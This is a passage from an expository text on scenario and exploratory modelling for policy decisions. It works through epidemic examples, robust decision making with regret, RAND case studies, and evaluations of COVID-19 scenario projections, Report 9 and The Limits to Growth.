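The hydrologists Keith Beven and Andrew Binley argued in 1992 for keeping every acceptable model of a river basin instead of only the best-fitting one. At about the same time, Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, explained how to learn from simulations that cannot predict, an approach he called exploratory modelling. RAND researchers then added ways to choose between options and revise the choice, and called the result robust decision making. Helbing made a similar case for models of society, calling his approach pluralistic modelling.

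### Four policies for two epidemics

Epidemics A and B have almost the same early case counts, but people stay infectious for five days on average in A and ten in B. Suppose the official can cut transmission by 40, 60 or 70 per cent, or do nothing, and can keep the cut in place for as long as necessary. A cut of 40 per cent leaves 60 per cent of the reproduction number, and the equation for the final size of an epidemic then gives the share of people infected by the end:

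| Lasting cut in transmission | Reproduction number in A | Infected in A | Reproduction number in B | Infected in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 80% | 3.0 | 94% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 31% | 1.8 | 73% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0% | 0.9 | 0% |

A figure of 0 per cent means the outbreak dies out after infecting a few people. Not knowing the infectious period matters most for the 40 per cent cut, where the two results are 42 percentage points apart, and does not matter for the 70 per cent cut.

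The official should also ask what would make the 70 per cent cut fail. Any epidemic that grows by 0.2 per day at the start has a reproduction number of $1 + 0.2D$, where $D$ is the average infectious period in days. The cut leaves 30 per cent of that, so it ends the epidemic if

$$0.3\,(1 + 0.2D) < 1,$$

which means that $D$ must be below about 11.7 days. Doctors therefore don't have to measure the infectious period exactly. They only have to establish that it is shorter than eleven days or so. If their data left open a period of 14 days, the reproduction number could be as high as 3.8, and the disease would still reach almost a quarter of the population under the 70 per cent cut. The official would then need a cut of at least 74 per cent.

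The table leaves out chance, which matters while few people are infectious. In the random version of the SIR model, if the reproduction number after the cut, $R$, is above 1, the chain of infections that starts with one person dies out with probability $1/R$. Suppose the 60 per cent cut lowers $R$ to 1.2 in epidemic B when ten people are infectious. All ten chains die out with probability $(1/1.2)^{10}$, or about 16 per cent. In the other 84 per cent of runs, the disease infects about 31 per cent of the population. An official who ran the simulation once might see the disease die out and conclude that the cut was enough.

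### Keeping every model that fits

Beven and Binley's method draws many parameter settings at random from wide ranges. The modeller runs the model with each setting, scores the result against the record of a river's flow, and discards the settings that score below a threshold. The forecast combines the results from the remaining settings, giving more weight to those that scored better. It therefore depends on the threshold the modeller chooses. A lax threshold keeps poor settings and widens the range of forecasts, while a strict one may exclude the true setting because the flow measurements contain errors.

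Models with different structures can also fit equally well. Helbing, in *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems*, gives the example of car-following models, which calculate how hard a driver accelerates or brakes from the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars. When researchers fitted several of these models to radar measurements, the errors were between 12 and 17 per cent, and on new data they were mostly between 17 and 22 per cent. No model was clearly the best, partly because drivers differ and the same driver behaves differently from day to day. Helbing expects other kinds of behaviour to vary even more.

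He concludes that modellers should keep several models, even contradictory ones, and weight each by how well it fits or predicts. Hurricane forecasters already combine models, and some aircraft have several control programs that settle disagreements by vote. Averaging improves a forecast when the models' errors partly cancel out, but it can mislead someone who has to make a decision. Epidemics A and B fit the early data equally well, so they would get equal weights. The average forecast for a 60 per cent cut would then be 16 per cent of people infected, which neither model predicts. It would be more useful to give the official both forecasts, 0 and 31 per cent, and explain that they differ because of the infectious period.

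In practice, modellers often fit a single model and then vary the policy. Elsenbroich and Badham (2022), in *Negotiating a Future that is not like the Past*, describe JuSt-Social, an agent-based model that helped planners in North East England estimate how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would need. Simulated people move at random and may infect those who come near them. Users represent rules such as social distancing by changing how active people are, and can shield some people by reducing their activity almost to zero. Users adjust these settings until the simulated hospital admissions resemble the real ones, then continue the run into the future under different policies.

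Elsenbroich and Badham call the results "justified stories". The theory in the model makes each story coherent, and the match with past data justifies taking it seriously, but nobody claims that it will come true. They warn that even a very realistic model may have the wrong causes, because different causes can produce the same outcome (equifinality). Planners who want a range therefore need several stories that match the admissions equally well, not just several policies applied to one story.

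### A run as an experiment

*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) uses an invented story to show how modelling goes wrong when prediction is impossible. American generals commission a complete simulation of combat, and the best experts include every detail that might affect a battle. The program grows to several million lines and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Nobody can tell why it produces its results. Critics find unrealistic results, each repair may introduce new faults, and the generals eventually abandon the program and start work on its successor.

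Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, defines exploratory modelling as the use of computational experiments to help people reason about systems with significant uncertainty. He thinks it is a mistake to treat a simulation of such a system as if it could predict. Engineers can check a simulated wind tunnel against a real one, but nobody can repeat a world war to check a combat model. Adding detail to a model that cannot be checked makes it look more realistic without making it more accurate. In his view, each run of such a model is an experiment that shows what would follow if the modeller's assumptions were true.

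This work produces an argument, which people should be able to check without trusting the computer. One useful kind tests an option under the assumptions least favourable to it. If the 70 per cent cut ends the epidemic with the longest infectious period that doctors consider possible, it also ends those with shorter infectious periods, and the official can argue for the cut without specifying the actual period. Bankes also recommends starting with simple models, finding out which factors affect the decision, and adding detail only on those factors.

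Analysts cannot run every combination of assumptions. Ten unknown quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, which would take over 300 years to run at one second each. Analysts therefore have to sample, and Bankes warns against testing only the extreme values of each quantity, because the result may change abruptly somewhere in between. In Granovetter's crowd with bell-curve thresholds, an analyst who tried standard deviations of 5 and 20 would see no riot in the first case and a riot of nearly everyone in the second, but would not learn that the change happens suddenly at about 12.2.

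### Choosing an option that holds up

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed robust decision making for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the possible values of its unknowns are, or how good the various outcomes would be. They look for a robust option, meaning one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. The usual approach is to find the best option for the most likely future, but that option may do very badly in another future.

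They measure this with regret, which is how much worse an option performs in a given future than the best option for that future. If $P(j,f)$ is the performance of option $j$ in future $f$, then

$$\text{Regret}(j,f) = \max_{j'} P(j',f) - P(j,f).$$

To calculate regret for the four epidemic policies, the official has to compare the harm of infections with the harm of restrictions. Suppose each per cent of the population infected counts as one point of harm, and each percentage point of the cut counts as half a point. In epidemic A, a 40 per cent cut then does 31 points of harm through infections and 20 through restrictions, a total of 51. The best policy for A is the 60 per cent cut, which does 30 points of harm, so the regret of the 40 per cent cut is 21.

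| Lasting cut | Harm in A | Harm in B | Regret in A | Regret in B | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 94 | 50 | 59 | 59 |
| 40% | 51 | 93 | 21 | 58 | 58 |
| 60% | 30 | 61 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 70% | 35 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The 70 per cent cut is robust, although it is slightly too strict if the disease turns out to be A. The official would have to be more than 84 per cent confident in A to prefer the 60 per cent cut on average harm. People who disagree about the probabilities may still agree that nobody is that confident in A.

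They may also disagree about the harms. If each percentage point of the cut counted as two points of harm, doing nothing would be the best policy in both epidemics. Simulation can't determine how bad a lockdown is compared with an infection, so Lempert and colleagues recommend judging the options by several sets of values and looking for one that does well under all of them, though sometimes no option does.

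Choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest also has weaknesses, which Lempert and colleagues take from the statistician Leonard Savage. A very unlikely future can determine the choice, and people who expect to lose can exaggerate the importance of the future that suits them. Lempert and colleagues therefore do not apply the rule mechanically. They search for futures in which a promising option fails, show them to the people involved, and consider probabilities only late in the analysis, when only a few unknowns still matter.

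Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global development in the twenty-first century. Their simulation, a modified version of a simple model called Wonderland, divided the world into a richer and a poorer region and had 43 uncertain inputs. Pollution damaged the environment once it passed a threshold, and the simulated governments could not know where the threshold was until they crossed it. The researchers scored the results in four ways, depending on whether they counted the environment and whether they counted the poorer region. No fixed policy did well in all the futures. A policy that set ten-year environmental targets, adjusted its measures every year to meet them and relaxed the targets if they became too expensive did well in a wide range of futures on all four scores.

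The researchers then asked colleagues to imagine surprises, added these to the simulation and tested the policy again. It still failed in some futures. The researchers describe the study as a demonstration of the method, since Wonderland was too simple to support actual recommendations. They think a more detailed model would have let them compare more policies, such as investment in education or scientific research, which Wonderland did not include, but would still have been unable to predict a century ahead.

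The method of Lempert and colleagues depends heavily on the variety of futures it simulates. A conclusion that holds in every simulated future also holds in reality if one of those futures is close enough to the real one. They would therefore rather include some futures that may be impossible than leave out one that might happen. They expect analysts to remove an implausible future only if it turns out to affect the decision.

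### Finding the conditions for failure

Robust decision making has also guided real plans. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 25-year plan, made in 2005, would increase the use of groundwater by 75 per cent and of recycled water by 600 per cent, but it took no account of climate change. RAND researchers simulated the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, water-saving technology, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 per cent above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

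The count does not mean that the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because nobody knew how likely each combination was. It was more useful to know what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain quantities mattered, and they led to high costs only in combination: at least 10 per cent less rain and snow, at least 3 per cent less of it seeping into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. The agency could then ask whether to prepare for that combination, which is easier to discuss than a forecast of the climate in 2030.

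The researchers next tested the same first steps with a review every five years. If the gap between expected supply and demand exceeded a set limit, the agency would take corrective action. This reduced the number of high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years reduced it to 25, and the agency chose that combination. An even larger set of early investments would have removed nearly all the remaining failures, but it would have been harder to carry out. Most of the improvement came from the commitment to review and adjust the plan, which required measuring conditions as they changed but not forecasting them better.

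RAND used the same approach to study terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so in 2002 the American government agreed to bear part of the losses from very large attacks. When Congress debated renewal in 2007, it wanted to know whether the scheme saved taxpayers money. The researchers varied 17 uncertain quantities over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of damage and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for anyway.

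The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both concluded that the scheme would cost taxpayers money, but to reach a single figure they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a disaster. The RAND runs showed that the scheme saved money under almost any other assumption. People only had to decide whether it was believable that politicians would refuse all help, without forecasting how they would behave. Congress renewed the scheme, and by RAND's own account the analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

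### Four kinds of range

A range of outcomes can mean different things, depending on what the analyst varied to get it. Here are four ranges for the 60 per cent cut in transmission, starting when ten people are infectious:

| Kind of range | What varies | Result for the 60% cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread over random runs | Chance events, within one model | In epidemic B, almost no infections in 16% of runs and about 31% infected in the rest |
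| Spread over models | The model or its parameters, among those that fit the data | 0% infected in A, 31% in B |
| Prediction interval | Everything that matters, weighted by its probability | If A and B are equally likely, a 58% chance that under 1% are infected |
| Set of scenarios | The conditions that the analyst chooses to examine | A comparison with cuts of 0, 40 and 70% |

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual outcome with a stated probability, such as the two-in-three range for a technology's cost in ten years. Calculating one requires a probability for each model and each chance event. The other ranges require less information and support weaker claims. For example, the distance between the best and worst scenarios measures how much the official can influence the outcome rather than how uncertain it is.

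An influenza simulation in the Living Earth Simulator paper by Paolucci and colleagues combines two of these ranges. The simulator, GLEAMviz, joins data on where people live and how they commute and fly to a model of infection. It simulated a pandemic like the swine flu of 2009, first with no antiviral drugs and then with treatment for 30 per cent of people with symptoms. For North America and Western Europe, the paper gives the median number of new cases over time and the range that contained 95 per cent of 100 random runs. With treatment, the epidemic peaked several weeks later. On 5 November, when the untreated epidemic was well under way in Europe, the treated one had infected very few people.

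A health ministry could use this result without knowing when the next pandemic will begin, because a delay of several weeks gives it more time to vaccinate. But the 95 per cent range covers only chance events in one model, so anyone who reads it as a prediction interval will be too confident. It does not allow for the virus being more infectious, or the drugs less effective, than the modellers assumed. Running the model 10,000 times instead of 100 would define the edges of the range more precisely, since only about five of the 100 runs fall outside it, but the range would still leave out those possibilities.

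Averages and ranges can also hide the fact that outcomes fall into separate groups. Helbing mentions a stretch of motorway that takes 2 minutes in free-flowing traffic and 20 minutes after the flow breaks down. "Between 2 and 20 minutes" is correct, but a commuter might take it to mean 11 minutes is likely. For systems with several stable states, analysts should report each group of outcomes separately, along with the conditions that lead to it.

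*Scenario-based projections of social processes*, an essay on the RAND method, suggests that even when the full range is very wide, a large share of the possible pathways may lie in a much narrower band. This can happen and is worth checking for, but the share depends on which assumptions the analyst sampled and how often. If the official ran epidemic A nine times for every run of epidemic B, the 60 per cent cut would succeed in 90 per cent of the runs, but that would not make the disease more likely to be A.

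### Where a few seconds of warning are enough

Some decisions are so easy to change that the people or devices making them hardly need a long-term model. Helbing uses traffic lights as an example. In a conventional system, a control centre measures traffic and applies a schedule worked out beforehand for a typical situation, such as a Monday morning or the end of a football match. Actual traffic never quite matches the typical situation, because the number of cars varies from one red light to the next. The centre also cannot calculate the best pattern in real time, because even 100 junctions with two settings each have more than $10^{30}$ possible patterns.

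In the alternative Helbing describes, sensors count the cars entering each section of road as well as those leaving it. A sensor 300 metres before a junction gives about 22 seconds' warning of a group of cars travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, enough for the light to turn green as they arrive. Junctions also have to coordinate with their neighbours, because one that only clears its own queue as well as it can may send cars into a road that is already full, and the queue then blocks the junction behind. The flexible lights reduced average delays for all forms of transport compared with a state-of-the-art conventional system.

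This works because a wrong decision wastes a few seconds and the next measurement corrects it. A city deciding whether to build a tunnel cannot rely on short-term anticipation in the same way, since it cannot move the tunnel when traffic changes. The harder a decision is to reverse, the more it matters to test it beforehand against many possible futures. The water agency was between these two cases because it could not undo its investments cheaply but could postpone some of them until a five-year review showed they were needed.

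### Faster simulations and their limits

Running every option in every surviving model takes a lot of computing, especially for agent-based models. A health department comparing four policies, each under 100 parameter settings with 100 random runs per setting, would need 40,000 runs. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) reports that a conventional simulation of New York City's 8.4 million people takes 50 hours, so one machine would need more than 200 years for the whole set. Chopra's software, AgentTorch, does one run in 5 minutes, which would reduce the total to about 140 days on one machine, or less than a day and a half on 100 machines.

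AgentTorch gains this speed by updating all the agents at once on graphics processors. Chopra reports even larger savings for calibration, which falls from 100,000 hours to 20 minutes, and for analysing the results, which falls from 5,000 hours to 10 seconds. The same comparison gives speed-ups of 3,000 and 5,000 times for these steps, far smaller than the times imply, so the exact gain is unclear. The figure of 600 times for a single run does match. The software can also combine data that stay on people's own devices or with the organisations that hold them, which might help with hidden variables such as app use and income.

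One of Chopra's examples of what-if analysis is a *British Medical Journal* study from when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. It used an agent-based model to examine whether health services should delay second doses to give more people a first one. The study identified conditions under which the delay would reduce deaths, and Chopra says it informed policy in several countries.

Analysts also need to know which unknowns matter most. The simplest method is to change one parameter at a time and rerun the model, which takes at least one additional run per parameter. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) measure the effects of all the parameters in a single run. They use automatic differentiation, a machine-learning technique that calculates, along with each result, how much the result would change if each parameter changed slightly. Agents'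 all-or-nothing choices interfere with this calculation, as they do with fitting, so the researchers modified three well-known models, including an SIR model with individual agents.

With this information they could fit the models using fewer runs than the same method needed without it. Their fitting procedure returns a probability for each combination of parameters instead of a single best one, so it keeps the combinations that explain the data about equally well. They also found that the calculated sensitivities were sometimes unreliable, particularly where agents' behaviour differed greatly from what a population-wide average would suggest. And a sensitivity applies only close to the values at which it was calculated, so analysts still need runs across the whole plausible range to find sudden jumps like the one in Granovetter's crowd.

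A modeller can also represent behaviour by describing a person's circumstances to a large language model and asking what that person would do, instead of writing rules for how people respond to a stimulus payment or a positive test. Chopra reports that simulations of this kind had been limited to between 25 and 1,000 agents, because asking about every person is too slow. Simulating 8.4 million New Yorkers who each make one decision a day for 100 days would require 840 million answers.

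Chopra's solution is to sort people into archetypes, groups of people in similar circumstances who probably make similar decisions, and to use the language model's answers for the whole group. With 100 archetypes, the same simulation would need only 10,000 answers. The 2026 system *PhysicsAgentABM* saves effort in a similar way by inferring hidden states for clusters of agents. Grouping probably does little harm in a large epidemic, where individual differences tend to average out. It is riskier where a few unusual people decide the outcome, as in Granovetter's two crowds, which differed in only one person.

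The choice of language model is an uncertain assumption. In Ashery and colleagues' experiment on conventions, for example, it affected how large a minority was needed to overturn an established convention. An analyst who simulates a policy 1,000 times with one language model sees how much the results vary between random runs, but that range may be narrow and wrong. To see how much they vary between models, the analyst has to repeat the simulations with several language models and several wordings of the question, and keep the combinations whose agents behave enough like real people in the available data.

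## How what-if analysis has performed, and the objections to it

An analyst can assemble a range of outcomes carefully and still be wrong about what would happen under the stated conditions. Comparing old what-if statements with later events would show how often this happens, but modellers rarely do this because the stated conditions rarely come about.

### Scoring a statement whose conditions did not hold

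Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, point out that a what-if projection can differ from events for two reasons. Either the world did not follow the scenario, or the model was wrong about the scenario. If $P$ is the projection, $O$ is what happened and $W$ is what would have happened under the stated conditions, then

$$P - O = (P - W) + (W - O).$$

The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the effect of actual conditions differing from the scenario. Nobody observes $W$, so the model's error can't be calculated directly from the data.

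The two errors can cancel out. Suppose modellers use the SIR model to project the size of an epidemic in a city where half the people have had a fully effective vaccine. They assume a reproduction number of 3, when it is really 2.5, and project that 29 per cent of the city will catch the disease. Only 44 per cent of people get the vaccine, and 29 per cent of the city does catch the disease. If half the city had been vaccinated, only 19 per cent would have caught it, so the model's figure was ten points too high. The shortfall in vaccination hid this error by making the real epidemic ten points larger.

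The simplest way to score such a projection is to compare it with events only where its conditions roughly held. But there is no rule for how close the match must be, so a lenient evaluator might accept 44 per cent as close enough to 50 and give this model full marks.

A better method is to put the conditions that did hold into the original model and run it again. With 44 per cent vaccinated, the model gives 38 per cent infected, 9 percentage points above the real figure of 29. The modellers must not use anything they have learned since, though they have an incentive to. Howerton and Lessler suggest that modellers prepare in advance a simple formula that gives the model's result for any value of the condition. Even then, the error at 44 per cent may differ from the error at 50, so evaluators have to repeat the comparison in many places with different vaccination rates to work out how the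 error varies with the rate.

Evaluators can also estimate $W$ itself, by comparing places with different vaccination rates to work out how many people would have caught the disease if 50 per cent had been vaccinated. This resembles ordinary research on cause and effect, and it needs good data on how else the places differ.

Howerton and Lessler tried all these methods on simulated outbreaks in 50 places, where they knew the true $W$. Comparing projections with events in the nearest scenario gave systematically biased estimates of the models' errors. Rerunning the models recovered the pattern of errors in 14 of 20 cases, and estimating $W$ did so in 10. These figures are favourable because every model in the test had roughly the right structure and the data were perfect.

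Climate researchers had already adjusted for conditions in a similar way. In a 2020 study, Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the warming that followed. After the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate, 14 agreed. James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988, for example, overestimated warming mainly because it assumed higher emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) than occurred.

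### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The most thorough evaluation of what-if projections for a social system is of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which brought modelling teams together from December 2020. By November 2022 it had completed 16 rounds of projections and published 14 of them. In nearly every round, the coordinators consulted health officials, chose two unknowns and set two values for each, giving four scenarios. A round might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant.

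Between four and nine teams then ran their own models on all four scenarios. They gave probabilities for weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths in each state over the next three to twelve months. The hub averaged these probabilities, so the final range reflects the disagreement between models. In later rounds, it dropped the highest and lowest probabilities before averaging.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the projections only where the scenarios' conditions had roughly held. They excluded all weeks after an unanticipated variant had become dominant and, for the other weeks, kept only the one or two scenarios closest to what happened, which left about 31 per cent of the material. Their main score rewards narrow ranges and penalises ranges that miss the outcome. The table gives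 it relative to the scores of two alternatives, an assumption that the epidemic would stay at its current level and a set of forecasts made four weeks ahead.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% ranges that contained the outcome, hub | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| The same for a typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Hub's error compared with assuming no change | 46% lower | 39% lower | 58% lower |
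| Hub's error compared with four-week forecasts | 48% higher | 41% higher | 104% higher |

A 95 per cent range should miss one outcome in twenty, but the hub's ranges missed about one in five. The paper's abstract describes this as near the target, which is generous for a miss rate about four times too high. A typical single model's ranges missed more than half of outcomes, so a health department that trusted one team would have been far more overconfident than one that used the hub. This is the best evidence available for keeping several models.

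Neither benchmark is ideal, because assuming no change for months during a pandemic is easy to beat, and the four-week forecasts used much more recent data for most of the period. The evaluators also chose the closest scenarios with hindsight, which helped the hub. Even so, the hub's central projections correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling in only 43 per cent of cases, against 33 per cent for random guessing. They identified just 24 per cent of the rises, when hospitals most need a warning.

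The scenario assumptions held up fairly well at first. For 14 of the 19 unknowns that the evaluators could check, the true value fell between the hub's two assumed values. But unanticipated variants made seven of the 14 published rounds out of date, after 22 weeks on average. The hub abandoned one other round before publication because the Omicron variant had arrived.

Good assumptions did not guarantee good projections. In the summer of 2021, most later estimates of the Delta variant's infectiousness fell between the two values the hub had assumed, yet its projections were badly wrong about the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people relaxed during a quiet early summer. The hub did best on the first Omicron wave, when it had early data from South Africa and behaviour stayed fairly stable over the three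 months. In 18 of 42 comparisons, projections from the scenarios closest to what happened did not get the best score, which suggests that some of the others scored well for the wrong reasons.

The hub's results for autumn 2022 informed the American decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. Officials making such a choice need to know how outcomes would differ with and without the policy, but the evaluation did not test whether the hub estimated those differences correctly. A model can misjudge the size of a wave and still rank two policies correctly, so the evaluation's scores are an imperfect guide to how useful the hub was.

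### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Sweden's Public Health Agency published scenarios throughout the pandemic, each with a single curve of daily cases. In *Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic*, Darabi, Galanis and colleagues (2025) compared 27 of these curves with the recorded cases by the timing of the peak, the total number of cases, and the speed of the rise and fall. Nine of the 27 resembled the recorded cases. The scenarios in a round contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. A fairer figure is that 7 of the 11 rounds contained at least one good match.

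The result depends on how similarity is measured. Darabi and colleagues set their threshold partly by judging by eye which curves were similar, and only three curves passed on all four of the measures they tried. They also did not check whether the conditions behind each scenario had held, so a curve may have matched by luck, like the projection for the half-vaccinated city.

For the winter of 2025–26 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) modelled two COVID-19 scenarios, one with a new variant that partly evades immunity and one without. According to its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, no such variant had become common by May 2026, so the main condition of the scenario without one roughly held. The models predicted the timing of the peak in hospital admissions well, with a central estimate of 10 January, about a week after the actual peak. But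 they overestimated its height. CDC had expected a peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 admissions per 100,000 people per week, and the actual peak was 2.0.

The error here came mostly from the model or its data, not the scenario. CDC lists possible explanations, including immunity from a large summer wave, milder variants and less testing, but does not choose between them. It correctly predicted that the combined peak for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (a common respiratory virus) would be within 20 per cent of the previous year's.

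One model can also do well in one year and badly in another, so a single good year is weak evidence that it will do well in the next. *A follow up report validating long term predictions of the COVID-19 epidemic* found that a British model had overestimated infections threefold and deaths by 40 per cent in the year to October 2023. *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* reports that the same project predicted deaths to within 20 per cent for the following year.

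### Report 9

The best-known what-if analysis of the pandemic is Imperial College London's Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Ferguson et al., 2020), published on 16 March. Ferguson and colleagues simulated the movements and contacts of individual people. They estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody acted to slow the virus. Moderate measures, which they called mitigation, would probably still leave hundreds of thousands dead and overwhelm intensive care. They preferred suppression, meaning measures to push the reproduction number below 1. Britain went into lockdown a week later.

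The 510,000 figure was conditional on no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, though people sometimes describe it as a failed forecast. Those conditions never held, so nobody could check the figure against the outcome. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* calls such scenarios "non-falsifiable", because modellers projected what would happen without the policies that governments adopted and typically did not model what would happen with them.

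Evaluators can partly get around this by rerunning the model with the measures that governments did adopt. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) did so with a rebuilt version of the Imperial program. The model matched British deaths well when the reproduction number was set between 3.0 and 3.5, higher than the 2.2 and 2.4 used in Report 9's mitigation scenarios.

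In the SIR model, a lasting cut in transmission of 55 to 58 per cent would end an epidemic with a reproduction number of 2.2 to 2.4, while a reproduction number of 3.0 to 3.5 requires a cut of 67 to 71 per cent. Report 9 was therefore too optimistic about moderate measures, and correcting the error strengthens its main recommendation. But this was not a clean test, because Rice and colleagues chose the reproduction number after seeing the deaths, and they accept that changes to other parameters might also have fitted the data.

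Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2024), in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, are more critical. They applied a newer statistical method to the early data and estimated that the reproduction number in London was already below 1 before the lockdown of 23 March. Either people had changed their behaviour voluntarily or Report 9's projections were wrong. If they are right, some people would have acted even without a lockdown, and the projected 510,000 deaths could not measure how many lives the lockdown saved.

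Rice and colleagues also pointed out a surprising result in the report's tables. Adding school closures to household quarantine, the isolation of patients and social distancing for people over 70 increased the total number of deaths. The closures held down the first wave so well that most people were still susceptible when the measures ended, and a larger second wave reached older people. This result followed from the report's assumptions, including that no vaccine would arrive. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, and from then on a vaccine might prevent any infection that had been postponed.

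### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) covered the period to 2100, whereas epidemic scenarios cover months. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the "standard run", with no major change in how the world had been developing, industry and population grew until some point in the twenty-first century and then fell steeply. In other runs the modellers assumed more resources, better technology, or deliberate limits on births and industrial growth.

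*The Limits to Growth* presented its curves as tendencies, not dated predictions, but readers often miss this distinction. Kaminski, Gramelsberger and Scheer (2023), in *Modeling for policy and technology assessment*, write that the study calculated the end of mankind by 2100 unless governments took drastic measures. In the study's standard run, population declines sharply, but humanity does not die out.

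In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run matched best. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data and slightly different runs. The closest matches were a run with twice the resources, which ends in collapse, and a run with rapid technical progress, which ends in a much milder decline.

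World3, a simple model from 1972, tracked several global trends for decades, which is impressive. But its runs resemble one another until about the present and differ mainly afterwards, so the data so far cannot show which ending is more likely. Epidemics A and B posed the same problem on a scale of weeks. The run with deliberate limits on growth fits the data badly, but that is not evidence against the model, because the world never adopted those limits.

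### Ranges without probabilities

Many users of scenarios complain that a list of possible outcomes does not help them choose. Climate researchers argued about this after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of future emissions in 2000 and declined to say which were more likely. Combined with uncertainty about the climate itself, the scenarios implied warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

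The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that officials have to weigh these possibilities, and that if experts refuse to give probabilities, less knowledgeable users will supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which have no frequencies to measure, and that expert guesses would give a false impression of precision.

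Later events support Schneider on at least one point, that people may assume a likelihood when scenarios are published without one. Researchers and journalists often treated the highest of a newer set of scenarios as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the scenario required roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100.

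Whether a scenario needs a probability depends on who controls its conditions. An official deciding whether to cut transmission by 60 or 70 per cent does not need the probability of a 60 per cent cut, because the size of the cut is the official's choice. The same official does need some idea of how likely a new variant is. Emissions can be either kind of condition. Governments negotiating a treaty partly choose them, but a city planning a sea wall has no control over them and needs at least a rough estimate of how likely different levels are.

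Rough odds are often enough. The choice between policies for epidemics A and B, for example, depended only on whether the chance of A was above 84 per cent. But when the critical probability falls in the middle of the range that reasonable people find plausible, the analyst has to estimate the probability or admit that the analysis does not settle the choice.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The biologist Stuart Kauffman makes a related argument about evolution. He uses the term "adjacent possible" for the new things that are one step away from what exists,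 and each one that appears brings others within reach. He thinks nobody can list all these possibilities in advance, just as nobody can list every use of a screwdriver.

Paolucci and colleagues, writing for FuturICT, accepted that the possible futures of society are too numerous even to begin listing, and that people keep changing the rules of the game they are playing. Yet they described the simulator's answers to "what-next" questions as a representation of the adjacent possible. A simulator can represent only the new things its designers have given it the means to produce, so FuturICT's could have covered at most part of the adjacent possible.

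The ozone hole shows that the objection matters in practice. Kaminski, Gramelsberger and Scheer report that neither model simulations nor satellite data had revealed it before 1985, when ground measurements showed a dramatic loss of ozone over Antarctica. Any comparison of policies using the existing simulations would have left the hole out. Within two years governments had agreed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, and this is partly why Hansen's 1988 scenario overestimated CFCs.

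Popper thought that his argument did not rule out conditional predictions, such as an economic theory's prediction of what will happen under certain conditions. An invention that the analysis did not list can make a what-if statement irrelevant, as the vaccine did to the finding about school closures, but it does not make the statement false.

Analysts can sometimes include a new thing without knowing exactly what it will be. After Omicron, the Scenario Modeling Hub added a hypothetical variant that evaded immunity to a stated degree, instead of waiting for particular variants to appear. Its later scenarios stayed usable until the evaluation ended. Similarly, a forecaster who extrapolates a technology's cost need not name the improvements that will reduce it. Such placeholders work for surprises that resemble earlier ones. For other surprises, people have to keep measuring and keep their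 decisions reversible where they can, like the scientists who noticed the missing ozone and the California water agency with its five-year reviews.

### Forecasts that change what people do

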